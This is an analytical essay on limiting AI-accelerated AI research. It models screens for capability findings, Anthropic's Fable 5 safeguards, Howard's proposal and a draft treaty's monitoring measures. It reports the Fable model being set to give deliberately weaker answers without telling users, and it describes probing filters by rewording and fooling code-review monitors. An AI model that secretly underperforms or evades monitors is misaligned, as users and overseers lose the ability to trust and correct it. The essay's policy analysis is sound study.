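*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. Such metrics could show that an operator's screen was failing overall, but not which findings it had missed.

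### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate screen raises mostly false alarms when capability-accelerating findings are rare. Suppose a research AI runs 10,000 experiments and 1% of them produce such findings. A screen that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest would flag 585 experiments, and 495 of them would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
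| Not accelerating | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are right is:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The rule would be a poor basis for automatic refusals, because the operator would lose 495 harmless experiments to stop 90 accelerating ones. It is more useful for deciding which experiments people should review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 585 flagged experiments would take about 146 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000.

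Cutting false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching the last few accelerating findings does. If the screen flagged 1% of the ordinary experiments instead of 5%, there would be 99 false alarms and about 48% of the flags would be correct. Catching all 100 accelerating findings while still flagging 5% of the ordinary experiments would raise the share only to 17%.

A 90% detection rate is probably too optimistic for a screen that runs before the experiment. If the 1% of experiments in question are those with the largest gains, and predicted and actual gains follow a joint normal distribution, a screen that flags 5% of the other experiments would catch about 64 of the 100 with predictions as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5's (R² of 0.49). With the weakest model's predictions (R² of 0.13), it would catch about 24. A screen that runs after the experiment can use the measured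 result and should do better.

The operator could also retest flagged findings on a larger model. If the retest confirmed 80% of the accelerating findings and 10% of the others, 72 correct flags and about 50 false ones would remain, so 59% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the operator would learn from the retest which tricks work at a larger scale, which is the knowledge it was worried about.

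Misses are hard to detect. Only about one unflagged experiment in 940 would be accelerating, so a random check of 500 would probably find none or one. Even a few misses could matter a lot. If misses are random and a single finding accounts for most of the total acceleration, as the switch to Transformers may have done, there is a 10% chance that it is among the ten the screen missed.

### Deciding whom to tell

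For findings that pass through review, an operator needs some way of choosing an audience. The following rule is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Share a finding with an audience if:

B > p × H

B is the safety benefit of that audience knowing, p is the probability that the finding then spreads to careless developers, and H is the harm if it does. The operator's profit doesn't count towards B.

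For the reordered training data, let H be 100 units. Publication would help safety researchers everywhere, a benefit of 30 units, but careless developers would certainly hear about it, so p is 1. The expected harm of 100 is greater than the benefit, so the operator shouldn't publish.

Sharing the finding with ten people at an outside safety group would have a benefit of 12. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The expected harm is then 9.6, so sharing is worthwhile. If each person has only a 95% chance of keeping it, the expected harm is 40, and the operator shouldn't tell them.

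The harm depends on how long competitors would take to discover the trick without the publication. Suppose the 100 units of harm represent the 93 days that a competitor gained by halving training costs in the earlier model of delay. If competitors would discover the trick in 21 days anyway, the harm falls to about 23 units, and publication now passes the test.

Passing the test only means that publication is better than silence. Publication has a net benefit of 30 − 23, or about 7 units, while telling only the trusted group gives 12 − 0.096 × 23, or about 10. If competitors needed only ten days, publication would be better, at about 19 units against 11. The operator should therefore compare the net benefits of telling each audience instead of telling every audience that passes.

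The rule also works better when applied to each part of a project than to the whole. The honesty method might have a public benefit of 60 and a harm of 5, so the operator could publish it with the ordinary data order and leave out the trick. Safety researchers would then have the result they most need.

### Four possible policies

An operator could ignore capability acceleration, flag it to humans, restrict sharing of the findings, or refuse to run the experiment. The table applies each policy to the 10,000 experiments, assuming for simplicity that the screen is equally accurate before and after a run.

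| Policy | Immediate result | Operator's own progress | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore acceleration | All 10,000 run as usual | Gains from all 100 findings | Whatever the operator normally publishes |
| Flag to humans | 585 reviews, 90 of real findings | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers |
| Restrict sharing | 585 results withheld, 495 of them harmless | Gains from all 100 findings | None of the 585 flagged results |
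| Refuse the experiment | 585 experiments lost, 495 of them harmless | Gains from only the 10 missed findings | Nothing from the 585 lost experiments |

Ignoring acceleration is defensible if the findings are small and competitors would make them within weeks. This is harder to defend as a research AI produces more findings, because many small gains can add up.

Refusal is the only one of these policies that keeps the operator from gaining the knowledge. But other developers can still run the experiment, and some of the refused experiments would have helped safety. Broad screens can also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic says that Fable 5 passes virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a less capable model, and so isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

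A refusal can also reveal the finding it was meant to prevent. If the research AI refuses to test a new order for the training data because it expects a large saving, an engineer who sees the refusal knows what to try. The AI should report its reasons to the overseers, not to the training team.

Restricting sharing keeps the knowledge available for safety work but does not slow the operator. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability to it. Refusing to run the experiment reduces the hazard, and restricting the result reduces exposure. Publishing the honesty method might make careless developers less vulnerable to accidents, which the other two options do not do.

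Flagging findings to people looks like the best starting point, because it has relatively few downsides and a reviewer can correct the many false alarms. A flag should trigger a temporary hold on sharing, with a deadline so that harmless results don't stay secret by default. Reviewers also need to be able to keep a finding out of the operator's next model. Otherwise, the policy would slow the operator no more than a policy that ignored acceleration.

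Refusal then makes sense only for the few experiments with a large expected compute multiplier, wide generality and little safety value. Even for these, the operator should first look for a safer version, as SciTrace does with risky laboratory steps. In the honesty project, the research AI could keep the data order fixed and vary everything else. It would still learn whether the honesty training works, though it might miss an effect of data order on honesty.

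## Attempts to restrict AI-assisted AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic began limiting how much one of its models would help people build frontier language models. This differs from an operator screening its own research AI, because the limits restrained Anthropic's customers rather than Anthropic itself.

The model was Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained, which only a few vetted partners could use. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, mainly in biology and hacking.

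### Anthropic's concern about speeding up others

Anthropic had explained the worry in February, in section 6.1 of its *Risk Report* (2026), which described several ways the company might help other developers build powerful systems sooner. They could train their models on Claude's outputs, though Anthropic's terms forbid this. They could get its methods through leaks or work them out by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more. So even if Anthropic kept its own models safe, other companies might build equally risky ones sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

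Anthropic was not sure that faster progress is worse overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to improve safety practices, and to write regulations. But it might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian countries. It might also mean that advanced AI arrives while developers still use training methods like today's, which Anthropic thinks are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware is plentiful enough to make progress even more abrupt.

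The argument about democracies concerns how fast they develop AI relative to authoritarian countries, so it supports withholding help from developers in authoritarian countries. The other two arguments concern how soon anyone develops advanced AI, so they count against slowing any developer down.

Section 6.1 doesn't list the most direct route, in which a competitor uses Claude to do its research. Anthropic tried to block this in June because recent models had become able to speed up their own development. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its own pace because of AI. But a smaller speedup would still help a competitor, since a lab working 20% faster finishes a year's work in ten months.

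### The hidden limits

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces the original wording of section 1.5 of the card. The limits applied to requests aimed at frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, designing AI chips, or writing the infrastructure to spread a training run across many machines. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

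Those small figures could still mean a lot of interference for the organisations concerned. Suppose that all the affected traffic comes from 0.1% of organisations, and that each of them uses Claude u times as much as the average customer. The share of their requests affected is:

0.03% / (0.1% × u)

That is 30% of their requests if they use Claude as much as the average user, or 3% if they use it ten times as much, which seems more likely for companies that build AI.

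Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered requests that concerned hacking, biology or attempts to copy Fable 5, and the user was notified. For requests about AI development, Fable 5 would answer less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic mentioned three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and retraining a small number of the model's parameters. The launch announcement described the other safeguards but not this one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found the description on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

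Anthropic gave no reason for hiding the limits until people objected. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly and interfere with few harmless requests.

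Hidden safeguards are indeed harder to probe. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute had recently published an automated attack that improves its prompts based on whether a safety filter flags them. An attacker who gets a slightly worse answer instead of a flag learns much less. But the essay also asks why, if hiding works better, Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against cyberattacks too, where misuse seems more urgent.

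Critics noticed the paragraph within hours. Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune and Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company published a revised card on 11 June.

### What Fable blocks now

In October 2026, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1, listed a slightly different set of blocked tasks. A kernel (last row) is a small program that carries out a calculation on a chip.

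| Version | Examples of limited tasks | What happens | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | Nothing |
| 11 June | The same | In the apps, Opus 4.8 answers; for software that calls the model directly, a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback | Which model answered, or the reason for the refusal |
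| October | Distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips | In the apps, an Opus model answers; otherwise as in June | As in June |

The list no longer includes pretraining pipelines, but it only gives examples, so Anthropic may still block them. Anthropic probably had a second motive for including kernels. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the safeguards also protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to optimise chips that foreign adversaries have developed.

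That aim differs from slowing down careless developers. A foreign company might be cautious and an American one reckless, and neither the choice of chip nor the subject of a request shows how careful a developer is. The classifiers (the automated filters that decide what to block) assess the task because they cannot examine a developer's safeguards.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including the user's message, files and search results. An attached document about training infrastructure could therefore cause a harmless question to be blocked. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

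Customers also pay for requests in this category that Fable refuses before producing any output. Anthropic says this charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, since repeated probing then costs money.

Outsiders know little else about how the safeguard performs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has no section on it, and the help page has no updated estimate of how much traffic the safeguard affects.

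### Objections to the safeguard

Much safety research is hard for a filter to distinguish from capability research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* lists interpretability and safety work on pretraining and later training as close to the boundary. Its author found that hardly any friends doing safety research could tell whether the limits would apply to them. These friends hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. The operator of the honesty project would have had the same problem.

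Anthropic replies that the classifiers are narrow and should not affect most AI research. A blocked researcher can still use Opus. One commenter on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. The request was plainly harmless, but the commenter thought Opus 4.8's work was still of high quality and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

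The loss is therefore the difference between the two models, which will matter more for difficult research. Anthropic could reduce this loss by giving vetted safety researchers full access. It has verification schemes for some work in biology and cybersecurity, but its help page doesn't mention one for AI research.

The hidden version damaged trust more than its small reach suggests. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it gets less intelligent without notifying him. Academics also worried that they couldn't benchmark such a model, since they wouldn't know which version they were measuring.

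A researcher near the boundary can no longer interpret a failure. Suppose that she thinks there is a 20% chance that the limits apply to her project, and that Claude's code contains a serious mistake 10% of the time normally and 40% of the time under the limits. After she finds such a mistake:

P(limits apply | mistake) = 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

A researcher can't tell whether her task was hard or Anthropic had weakened her assistant. If she started from the 0.03% rate for traffic as a whole, she would put the chance that it had been weakened at about 0.1% and could ignore it. Secrecy mostly harms people whose work is near the boundary of what is restricted, including many safety researchers.

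It is hard to know whether secrecy would have stopped the intended targets. One commenter on the essay expected a state-backed team to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen the model's full effort on AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. If that is right, honest researchers would also have had difficulty recognising them.

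Making the limits visible had a drawback. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Real frontier development is rare, so even with a small error rate, most flags would be false alarms. But users can report false alarms they can see. The earlier essay argues that such complaints have made Anthropic's filters more accurate in the past, and that hidden limits could have expanded without anyone outside the company noticing.

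By September, Anthropic said frontier development was among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It gave no figures, so nobody can compare the visible version with the hidden one.

Willison welcomed the reversal but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert thought Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model, but had asked why AI research didn't get a visible classifier like the other categories. When Anthropic added one, he credited the company for changing quickly but said the change had not fully repaired the broken trust.

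Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the safeguard. The company's terms already forbid customers from building competing models with Claude, and it calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the June card. As with Anthropic's unpublished research, outsiders can't tell whether the safety or commercial motive matters more.

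### Howard's counter-proposal

Anthropic meanwhile keeps using its own models to build better ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but that it was not slowing development broadly.

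Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, thought this was the opposite of the safe path. He argued that if the leading laboratory uses the best model for frontier research and denies it to everyone else, the frontier still advances and the leader's advantage grows. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

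A leading AI company that is obliged not to use its newest model for AI research can continue that research with people and older models, and a rival that has the model can overtake it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its model doubles the pace of research. If only the rival uses the model, the rival makes twelve months of ordinary progress in six months while the leader makes six, and they draw level. Until then, the frontier advances at half the speed it would if the leader used its own model. After that, the obligation has to pass to whichever company is ahead.

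The proposal would reduce the concentration of power, which was part of Howard's complaint. But it would give the extra speed to every other developer, including those with weak safeguards, which would worsen the problem Anthropic was originally worried about. Someone would also have to identify the leader, and a company with a stronger unreleased model could rank second publicly while using that model every day. The leader would also give up its most valuable research tool, so it is unlikely to volunteer unless its rivals make a similar promise.

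Anthropic's later 14-day rule restrains the leader much less, because it only delays the use of each new model for research.

### Requests and findings

The Fable safeguard screens requests, not findings, so it could allow the honesty project, which could still produce the training trick. Even if Fable then refused further work, the operator would already have the finding, and an engineer could build it into a large training system without Fable.

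Conversely, the safeguard may block a company that asks for help with ordinary, well-known training infrastructure, even though its project contains no new idea. The safeguard limits a kind of work, and it affects the spread of hazardous knowledge only indirectly, by making some findings slower to produce or use. Anthropic handles its own findings under a separate policy of generally not publishing capabilities research.

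A blocked developer can also turn to Opus or to another company's model. The restriction slows that developer by no more than Fable's advantage over the best alternative, and this advantage shrinks as rivals release better models. One company's limits are therefore unlikely to slow the field for long.

### The draft agreement on research

A treaty could bind every developer at once. In 2025 Scher, who works at MIRI, and several colleagues published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence by controlling AI chips and restricting AI research. Scher explains in his 2026 paper that the agreement needs both measures because better algorithms and data would continue to make AI more capable if governments capped only computing power. With algorithms improving threefold a year, after two years a developer under a fixed cap could train a model that would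 have needed nine times as much computation at the start.

The draft divides restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research. The restrictions focus on work likely to advance frontier capabilities. They might also cover the design of better AI chips and research that would undermine the agreement's checks, such as ways to train one model across many small, scattered data centres. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to run existing models for customers, but would have to stop frontier capabilities research.

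Scher's paper deliberately leaves open where to draw the boundary between permitted and banned research, which is the hardest problem for a finding that emerges from safety work. The honesty project would probably count as controlled research, because it resembles work the agreement would ban, but the reordered training data might be banned as soon as somebody tried to develop it.

Each country would have to outlaw and prevent the restricted research, with penalties that could include prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, ten years at 10% would produce about one year's worth of today's algorithmic progress, or a threefold gain. Governments would then have to keep slowly lowering the cap on computing power. Progress might fall less than effort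 if the people who continued were the most capable or determined.

### Checks on plans, code and results

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others are complying, including whistleblowing and international search warrants. Three resemble the screens an operator might put around a research AI.

Organisations doing controlled research could have to register their plans before starting. An automated system might read the plans, which would make review much faster than it is at the boards that now approve medical experiments. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, because a violator would usually have had to bypass registration. However, a plan can't list unexpected findings. The plan for the honesty project, for example, would not have mentioned cheaper training.

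Organisations could also be required to submit their results for review before publishing them. This has precedents in the United States, where the law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the start and, since 1951, has let the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. A reviewer would see the actual saving from the reordered training data, so this check should miss less than a review of plans. But it would not stop a company from keeping the finding secret and using it. The leading companies already keep much of their capability work private, so the burden would fall mostly on researchers who publish.

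Automated code review would cover unpublished work. An AI system would read all the code at organisations likely to do banned research, and possibly their experiment logs and documents. It could flag code that contains a new training algorithm, for instance, without revealing the details to inspectors. Inspectors would need to be sure that the review took place every time, and that nobody could trick the system or train it to overlook violations.

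Such a review would probably be better at catching long projects than small findings. If it recognises each suspicious change to the code with probability d, and a project needs n such changes, the chance of catching the project is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each change (d = 20%), a project that needs ten changes has an 89% chance of being caught. Reordering the training data may take only one change, which would have a 20% chance of being caught. The formula assumes that the chance of catching each change is independent of the others. If a developer finds one disguise that fools the reviewer, it will probably work for all ten changes.

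Another of Scher's measures would have inspectors, or software acting for them, examine the methods used in large training runs on monitored chips. This would help with findings that the other measures miss. Someone could still discover the training trick in secret on eight chips, but couldn't openly use it in a frontier run. Of the four decisions an operator faces, this measure applies to the use of a finding, when it is too late to control the experiment.

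The treaty's closest equivalent to the Fable safeguard is monitoring AI systems while they run. Classifiers would examine users' prompts and the models' outputs and tool use for signs of banned research. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses their classifiers already look for. Proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder.

### How automation changes the checks

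Today, frontier research needs skilled people as well as chips. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. That is few enough for governments to watch the most important ones, and any of the researchers could become a whistleblower. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model. Copies of a model are easy to make and much harder to find than people, particularly if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

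Automation makes known projects easier to monitor, though. The legal and moral objections to recording everything an employee writes at work are much weaker for an AI system, and inspectors can search a research AI's logs. So whether automation makes restrictions easier or harder to enforce depends on how many chips governments can locate. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

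An agreement might therefore try to prevent research AIs from existing. One suggestion in Scher's paper is to limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and to require a low score on tests of AI research ability. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score wouldn't prove that a model was safe. Such a rule could also prevent people from using a Scientist AI for AI research.

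Governments have a better chance of keeping capable research AIs from spreading if they reach an agreement before such models are widespread, because people may already have copies by the time a later agreement is reached.

### Objections to research restrictions

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these measures for political repression, surveillance, or the suppression of legitimate research. Polygraph tests and software that monitors employees would be intrusive even when used honestly, though secure channels for whistleblowers are much less so. He also accepts that well-meaning officials might write poor rules that damage research nobody intended to restrict. Researchers blocked by a treaty might face prosecution for trying elsewhere, whereas someone blocked by Fable can switch to another model within minutes.

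Checking compliance with these restrictions would create a security risk. A body that reviewed every research plan and result would hold a collection of the world's most useful capability findings, with notes on which ones matter. A spy would learn more there than at any single company. Automated review that reported only violations would reduce the risk, but somebody would still have to examine disputed cases.

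Supporters of a halt can reply that these drawbacks are justified if the alternative is a serious chance of human extinction, which is what they want a halt to prevent. People who think that chance is small, or that delay wouldn't reduce it, have little reason to accept such intrusive controls. Better verification can make it easier for countries that already want a halt to trust one another, but it can't settle that disagreement.

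### A company's safeguard and a treaty

The table compares the Fable safeguard with the draft agreement, assuming that governments adopted the measures described above.

| | Fable safeguard | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anthropic's customers, but not Anthropic | Signatory countries and the developers in them, including the leaders |
| What is screened | Requests and the material the model reads | Plans, code, results, large training runs and AI use on monitored chips |
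| Who checks | Anthropic | Inspectors from a body that could include several countries |
| Easiest way round | Use another model | Use chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Status | In use since June 2026 | A draft, with some of the necessary technology still undeveloped |

Anthropic could introduce its safeguard without anyone's permission and correct a mistake in two days. A treaty would take far longer to agree and amend, so errors in its definitions would last longer. But it would bind the leading laboratory, as Howard wanted. It would also stop frontier research at the other laboratories, instead of giving them the leader's model.

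Anthropic's safeguard on AI development has had little outside scrutiny. The June card has sections on outside testing of the cybersecurity safeguards, but none for this one. METR reviewed a different subject, the part of the February Risk Report on automated research, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so by the time of the August report.
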